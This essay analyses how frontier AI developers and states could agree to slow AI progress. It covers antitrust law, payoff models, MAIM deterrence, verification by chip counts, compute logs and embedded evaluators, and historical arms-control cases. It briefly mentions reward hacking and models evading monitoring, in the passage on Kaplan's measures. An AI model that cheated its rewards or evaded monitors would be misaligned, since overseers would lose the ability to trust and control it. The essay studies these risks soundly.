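In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds regardless of the reasons for them, including agreements simply to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as one of these. A court would be much less likely to do so for an agreement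 to invest together in safety research that let each company choose its own timetable.

Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards frontier AI because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But to test this, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

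The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself, because there is no agreement, and the most risk if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor fall in between. The commitments, notifications, checks and punishments for cheating that make a pause work also prove that the companies had an agreement.

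In the payoff example, the risk of lawsuits under competition law lowers the payoff for holding back together. If the expected cost to each side is 0.5, that payoff falls to 3.5. Even with the penalty of 2 for cheating, each side must then be 80% sure that the other will hold back, instead of two-thirds sure, for holding back to be the better choice. If the expected cost is 1, holding back is not the better choice however much each side trusts the other.

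In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether AI developers need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with each other. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks and did not need a waiver.

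According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, the three companies' talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down. The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that two former competition officials, Jonathan Kanter and Álvaro Bedoya, agree that companies need no antitrust exemption to work together on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing and sharing threat information lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a weak defence for a pact to slow innovation.

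Lehane was therefore probably right about the talks he described, and Amodei had good reason to worry about anything closer to a shared limit on the pace of development. OpenAI itself had raised that possibility in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that developers could collectively agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

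On September 18, four consumers used both companies' statements as evidence in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging an illegal agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint contains no leaked documents. It presents Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. Public support for pacing is weak evidence of a binding agreement, but the suit will make any company's lawyers more cautious about conditional pledges. By mid-November the court had not settled the question.

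Critics of an antitrust exemption think the companies want to protect themselves from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules.

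The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because a slowdown could raise the leading companies' profits partly by giving customers worse products at higher prices. The companies' gain from 2 to 4 would then overstate the gain to everyone else. An agreement that limits only dangerous capabilities and leaves companies free to compete on everything else, including price, would be easier to defend.

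Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though customers and state governments could still sue. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control and cyberattacks. As described, it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

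Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In the payoff example, such a law would both remove the cost of lawsuits and penalise racing. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. For that reason, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to control the pace of American developers. Congress has not passed such a law, and a law in one country cannot bind developers in another.

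### Threats in place of an agreement

Countries that cannot reach an agreement may still deter each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could work under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, an idea modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state seems close to gaining sole control of superintelligence, others can sabotage its project, for example by cyberattack. Since every state knows this, none should try to race ahead. The paper was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had bought the "AI war" advertisement two months earlier. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

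A threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone, much as a penalty does. Suppose a successful attack wipes out the racer's lead and cuts its payoff from 5 to 2. If the attack succeeds with probability *s*, racing alone is worth 5 − 3*s*, which is less than 4 when *s* is above one-third. The threat must also be believable. A state that falls behind gets 0, and wiping out its rival's lead would raise that to 2, so it would attack if the harm to itself were less than 2. An attack that might start a war could easily do more harm than that.

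Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is worth considering, especially if there is strong evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is near. Its great attraction is that each side tries to slow the other instead of speeding itself up. But they doubt it could stop AI progress permanently and warn that it could lead to military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

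Developers need strong defences to keep thieves and terrorists away from their models, but MAIM depends on their projects staying vulnerable to foreign governments. MAIM also requires states to recognise when a rival has gone too far. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

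MAIM also does not address competition between companies in the same country, which cannot lawfully sabotage one another. It might even make that competition harder to control if a government treated every foreign warning as a reason to protect its own developers.

### When no agreement can hold

Some parties would gain nothing from an agreement, perhaps because they see little danger in AI. This situation is known as deadlock. Verification would not change their minds, since they don't fear being cheated. Unless another party can compensate them, the only options are to persuade them that the danger is greater or to make racing less attractive.

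Others would benefit from an agreement but would still break it. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes a situation called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, this situation ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. By this reasoning, Amodei's proposal to restrict China's chips matters less than his suggestion to share information about incidents with Beijing. Chip limits could still provide more time by slowing the sprint.

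In the same model, a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for any agreement. In the payoff example, if racing alone were worth 20 instead of 5, the expected penalty would have to exceed 16. Talk of a winner-takes-all race can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, as well as help start the race.

Repeated dealings don't protect an agreement if both sides know when the contest will end. Neither side fears retaliation after the last round, so both race in it. Knowing this, they have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agreement to slow down until a fixed date is vulnerable to this problem unless it includes penalties or the parties expect to need each other's cooperation afterwards.

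Uncertainty about where the danger begins can also undermine cooperation. In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg asked groups to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Groups that knew exactly how much they had to contribute usually avoided the loss, while groups that knew only a range almost always suffered it, because each person could hope that a smaller total would be enough. Nobody knows at what capability AI becomes catastrophic, so negotiators might do better to choose a cautious limit that everyone can recognise than to wait for scientists to find the true one.

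## How rivals could check that an agreement is kept

A developer that would hold back if it trusted its rivals needs evidence of what they are doing. In the payoff example with a penalty of 2 for cheating, it must be at least two-thirds sure that its rival is holding back. Suppose it is 50% sure before an inspector visits the rival. If the inspector catches 80% of breaches and wrongly accuses 10% of honest parties, a clean report raises the developer's confidence to 82%. If the inspector catches only half of all breaches, a clean report raises it to 64%, which is too low. With the same starting confidence and rate of false accusations, the inspector must catch at least 55% of breaches for a clean report to be enough.

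Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but false alarms add up. If the same inspector reports every month, an honest party has a 72% chance of at least one false accusation within a year, and a harsh response to each one would soon end the agreement.

### What there is to observe

An agreement could limit several things, and some are much easier to see than others.

| What to observe | Who could observe it | Main difficulty |
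|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip makers, customs officers, governments with satellites | Owning chips reveals little about their use |
| Large training runs | Cloud companies, inspectors who can read the computer logs | Smaller runs can now produce strong models |
| AI-run research | People inside the company | It resembles ordinary use of AI |
| Model capability | Testers with access to unreleased models | Companies keep their best models private for months |
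| Releases | Anyone | They come after the company has already used the model |

### Chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Few companies can make advanced ones, and a large data centre needs buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already estimates the size of large data centres partly from such images. By tracking chips, rivals could detect a build-up of computing power and estimate the most training a company or country could do.

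Counting chips cannot show whether their owner is using them to train a new model or to serve customers, a problem that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) shares. Inspectors would also miss chips that smugglers had moved or that a developer was renting abroad under another name. Governments could build on their existing export licences and customs records, but Chinese companies' success in getting American chips shows that these have large gaps. China would also have to let inspectors count the chips it makes itself.

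### Declared training runs

Developers could declare their computing work to an inspector, who would compare the declarations with the data centres' records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this might work for limits on research computing like those Lifland and colleagues propose. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and which model, code or data it used. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that do not. Every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check the company's work.

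In one example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable, while one that is slowing down uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers.

Inspectors would see a large undeclared training run in the logs of any data centre they knew about. The logs would not cover work on outside computers, and a company could disguise capabilities research as something else. Many experiments make a model both safer and more capable, so Dean and Larsen count these as capabilities work. Some customers forbid the company to store their text, so an auditor could not read what those jobs did.

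Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against companies trying hard to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error around 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that declared 20% might be using 26%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. The scheme dates from November 2026 and remains a proposal, but Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It devoted 6% of its research computing to safety in one week of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

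Advance declarations would also help outsiders check announced delays. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. An auditor who already had the schedule could have confirmed the change.

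OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It says the pause hurt its competitive position, and that it didn't know whether other companies were working to comparable standards.

### Evaluators inside the company

Computer logs show little about how capable an unreleased model is or why managers overruled a safety team. Amodei therefore wants companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors have at some banks. He considers this the key step in checking any commitment to slow down. Anthropic started with a team from METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

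Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

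Evaluators with inside access can see research run by AI, which outsiders cannot. Anthropic, for example, has promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it, though safety research is exempt. An evaluator could compare the date training ended with the records of who used the model, but would still have to judge which projects were really about safety.

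Six people cannot read everything a frontier company produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. More importantly, bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Reuters also reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

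Giving independent evaluators access is still the most developed way to check what happens inside a company. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several American companies have since pledged to admit independent evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Chinese developers are not part of these arrangements.

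### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company hides from its auditors, such as a secret contract for computing power or an instruction to mislabel research. Suppose 50 people know about a breach and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If only 10 people know, the chance falls to 18%, so a company is much less likely to be exposed if it keeps the secret within a small team.

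Automation may make it easier to hide a project that breaks an agreement, because fewer people will need to know what a project is for as AI systems take over more research. Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026 and took some part in more than 90%.

Legal protection makes people more likely to report violations. An expert group advising California recommended such protection, along with outside evaluation, in a draft report in March 2025, according to Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report*. California later passed a law, SB 53, that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. An employee who revealed only that a company had exceeded an agreed limit might not qualify, so an agreement would need its own protections. These would help little in a country that punishes people for passing information to foreigners.

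### METR's study of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project was separate from the new team of embedded evaluators, but it is the best trial so far of what outsiders can learn from deep access. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

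METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

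Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

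This is precise enough to warn people that something has changed, but not to enforce an exact limit. If an agreement had capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic could have pointed to analyses that put its progress below the cap.

Access still revealed things outsiders would have missed. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump and then carried on at its usual pace, but the unreleased models made the acceleration clear. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one understated the speed-up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the private version, Anthropic added that it was "plausible" the pace had more than doubled, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*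 (2026). METR nevertheless agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

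McCandlish's reason is serious, because publishing better training methods could intensify the race that the study was meant to explain. But Anthropic could also use it to justify hiding embarrassing evidence, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing material it applies to. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A government body that could read it in confidence would give the public a second opinion without revealing the details to Anthropic's rivals.

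### What to measure

Inspectors also need a way to measure AI development. Computing power looks like the simplest measure, because they can calculate the operations in a training run from the number of chips and the time it took. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

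A chip like Nvidia's H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ would need only 2,900 over the same period. If each chip cost $30,000, the smuggling network that moved or tried to move $160 million worth of chips was dealing in about 5,000, enough to finish the smaller run in under two months.

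In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) concluded that computers outside any monitoring system might soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they were not already. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said only that "most" of its Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, so its most powerful ones may have used more. In that case, a limit on computing power would still cover some of the systems that matter most. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. That would cover more models, but inspectors would have to find much smaller training runs, and the threshold would need to fall again as training methods improved.

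OpenAI proposes perplexity instead, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's prediction of the next word or part of a word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Developers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

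Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, can reveal progress that computing power would not. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) use OpenAI's figures for 13 models to calculate that the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may result from how it was measured, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

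Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes:

- Companies test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small gains may mean larger leaps in ability as models approach it.

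Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how serious the third weakness is. The figures in the table come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of his post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. A developer that wanted to seem less advanced could also report its loss on text that its model predicted badly, so an agreement would need a common test that inspectors ran themselves.

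Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and embedded auditors. He also suggests waiting before using a new model to develop its successor. Inspectors can measure a wait in days, and Dean and Larsen think their logs could verify it, but the parties would have to agree which models were advanced enough to require the wait and which uses to ban during it.

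### What rivals need to know about each other

Race models seem to count against some of this openness. In Armstrong's model, two teams that learn each other's capabilities run a higher risk of disaster than two that know only their own, though the model includes no agreement or inspector.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's fear of being overtaken creates a 60% risk of disaster. If an inspector can assure the leader that the follower is taking every precaution, the leader can do the same and still finish first. The risk then falls to zero, even though neither team has learned anything more about the other's capabilities.

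The follower could still gain by secretly cutting corners, because overtaking the leader would be worth about 0.8 to it and staying behind is worth 0.5. The inspector must therefore keep checking, and the follower must expect either a penalty of more than 0.3 or a response from the leader before the race ends.

The safest arrangement would therefore give rivals strong evidence that everyone is complying but reveal little about each one's capabilities. An intermediary could inspect a company's logs and models and report only whether it had kept to the limit. METR did something close to this at Anthropic, publishing its conclusions but leaving out the methods that might help competitors.

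In practice, it is hard to show compliance without also revealing capability. If a developer has to pause at an agreed threshold, pausing reveals that it has reached the threshold. Pachocki accepted a similar disclosure when he published OpenAI's perplexity scores, which he said would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Such knowledge is sometimes useful, since a leader that wrongly believes a rival is close behind will take less care than its lead allows.

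An intermediary helps only if all the parties trust it. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept the findings of a Californian nonprofit that American companies had invited in, and the American government would doubt a Chinese evaluator for the same reason. Unless the two governments can agree on joint inspectors, each will have to rely mainly on what it can observe without the other's permission, which is mostly chips and data centres. Those observations become less informative as strong models need less computing power.

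## What past races and agreements show

People who wanted to limit a dangerous technology have often had to guess what their rivals were doing, usually with less evidence than satellites and chip records now provide. Some feared rivals who had already stopped pursuing the technology, and others signed treaties that their rivals were secretly violating.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, saw that if each split released more neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. He tried to stop physicists outside Germany from publishing anything that would help Hitler build one.

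Szilard's plan protected scientists' credit for their discoveries, as Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret*. They would still send papers to journals, so that the date would prove who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Even Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University and disliked secrecy, had agreed to accept the majority's decision.

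Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If another team published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy, and a mistaken news report suggested that Americans had already announced the key result. Joliot's team therefore had little reason to expect the restraint that most of the others were ready to show, and an assurance game fails when players lack that expectation.

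In April 1939 French physicists published their estimate that each uranium nucleus releases three to four neutrons when it splits. Weart credits the paper with setting off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret worked better. In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists held back the sensitive ones, which Breit expected to publish later with their original dates. Columbia had already withheld Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. This time the physicists had a common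 enemy, and nearly every American paper passed through a few journals. But they were limiting what Germany could learn from them, and some went on to build the bomb.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who led the research in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that German scientists knew as much as American ones. Around that time, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and continued only small-scale research on reactors.

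By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic project would not produce a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies reached the same conclusion. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when it became clear that there was no race. The United States went on to drop atomic bombs on Japan, which was not close to having one.

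Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable because Germany had begun its own research early and had excellent physicists. The mistake was that nobody had decided what evidence about Germany would be enough to stop it. Qian found that people in Washington who want a larger lead over China have made the same mistake.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. American intelligence agencies expected this too, according to an internal review in a CIA (1970) file.

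| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | Between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Already in place |

The Soviet Union had deployed two intercontinental ballistic missiles by the end of 1960, and the United States was never behind, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the number during the controversy at four. Even the low end of the range that US agencies gave in 1960 was at least 35 times the true number. The agencies disagreed within that range, with the Air Force favouring the top, but the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records that all of them thought more than 200 unlikely.

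The first figure for Soviet missiles described what the Soviet Union could build if it tried. The Defense Department did not start telling Congress what the Soviets would probably build until 1960. Intelligence agencies knew a good deal about the missile from watching test flights, but almost nothing about production. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 admitting that he would have preferred to give no numbers. The analysts gave numbers because the threat was so serious and military planners wanted them. They also decided that a lack of evidence of missiles was not evidence that there were none.

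The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the error worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He later told his son that the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. High estimates also suited the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who was running for president. Similar pressures are likely to affect estimates of a rival's progress in AI, because the companies that know most about the technology also gain from alarm about China.

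Photographs from the first spy satellites did much to correct the estimates in 1961. Kennedy was president by then, and his administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The race had begun with a false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead, but the Soviet Union built up its own force and did overtake the United States in ICBMs by about 1970. Historians disagree about how far the American build-up caused this.

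Anyone can test the AI models that Chinese companies release, so estimates of their lag differ by months rather than by a factor of 35. The missile gap is a better warning about claims that outsiders cannot test, such as claims about what Chinese leaders intend.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. But at the end of 1971, just as it was agreeing to the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

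The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually involved 40 to 50 facilities, and some could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more effective as weapons. They worked on agents including plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, says Marburg virus kills over 80% of the people it infects.

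The Biological Weapons Convention lacked verification. Britain's first draft included inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The West got its first inside account of the expanded Soviet programme in October 1989, when the director of one of its laboratories defected. This evidence alone did not end the programme. American and British officials pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it, but three military institutes remain shut to outsiders.

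Soviet officials used the "others will continue" argument about the United States after it had stopped developing biological weapons. Zilinskas finds that leading biologists told the government it needed genetic engineering to match American weapons research. Many of them cared little about weapons but wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics, which had fallen decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. The military was the surest source of that money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who led the campaign, supposedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

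The United States also gave the Soviet Union a reason to believe the claim. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information through a double agent, and for more than a year after Nixon's decision they sent messages saying that a secret American programme was continuing. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Soviet officials increased anthrax production at least partly because they believed such claims. Leitenberg notes that the Communist Party documents researchers have obtained never mention the false messages, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence about a 1971 decision.

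Giving up biological weapons was the right decision for the United States, even though it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them. Both countries had programmes in 1969, so Soviet weapons did not replace American ones, and a continued American programme would have added its own risk of an accident. An anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Frontier AI developers who work side by side also each add their own risk.

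Continuing the American programme would also have helped the Soviet Union by giving its designers more to copy. Leitenberg finds that nearly all the later Soviet research followed directions already visible in the American programme, and that Soviet designers apparently copied weapon details that the Pentagon had carelessly published.

The strongest objection is that the Soviet Union gained a weapon against which, Zilinskas thinks, NATO countries could hardly have defended themselves. But American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from smallpox. Vaccines and better intelligence would have helped more, and Nixon's decision allowed defensive research to continue. America also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that unilaterally gave up AI research might have no such protection if AI gave its rival a decisive advantage. The case therefore supports unilateral restraint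 only where the rival's gain would not be overwhelming.

### From a moratorium to a test ban

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had spread around the world. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, having just finished a large series. The United States and Britain carried on with the tests they had planned, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. From early November 1958, however, all three countries stopped testing for almost three years, each having promised to do so only as long as the others did.

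American opponents of a permanent ban, such as the physicist Edward Teller, said that the Soviet Union would cheat by testing underground, where large caverns could muffle the shock. The Soviet government did break off the moratorium, but it did so openly. It announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months. One of them, at about 50 megatons, was the largest human-made explosion ever. Soviet scientists had clearly been preparing while negotiators were talking in Geneva.

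No treaty required the moratorium on nuclear testing, and the only penalty for ending it was that the other side could test again. President Eisenhower said in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet officials complained that this benefited the West. The United States returned to underground tests within two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but took until April 1962 to begin a large series of atmospheric tests. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

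The 1963 test ban treaty succeeded by leaving out underground tests, which the parties could not agree on how to verify. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to enforce a ban on all tests, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. The two governments and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside with instruments that picked up radioactive debris and shock waves. Negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks. Both leaders had seen in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 how close they were to war, and Kennedy had announced in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests.

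None of the three countries tested in the atmosphere again. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air, which had nearly doubled in the northern hemisphere, has been falling since the mid-1960s. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, but neither could threaten the superpowers' lead by testing, and the three countries stayed in the treaty.

The nuclear arms race continued after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests, which the treaty allowed. A limit on large AI training runs could similarly shift effort elsewhere, but it might still be worth having if the large runs were the most dangerous, as atmospheric tests were for public health.

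### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, but few other countries did. American producers argued that further limits at home would only shift sales to foreign competitors. Their argument had some merit, because uses other than spray cans grew, and world production had roughly recovered by the mid-1980s.

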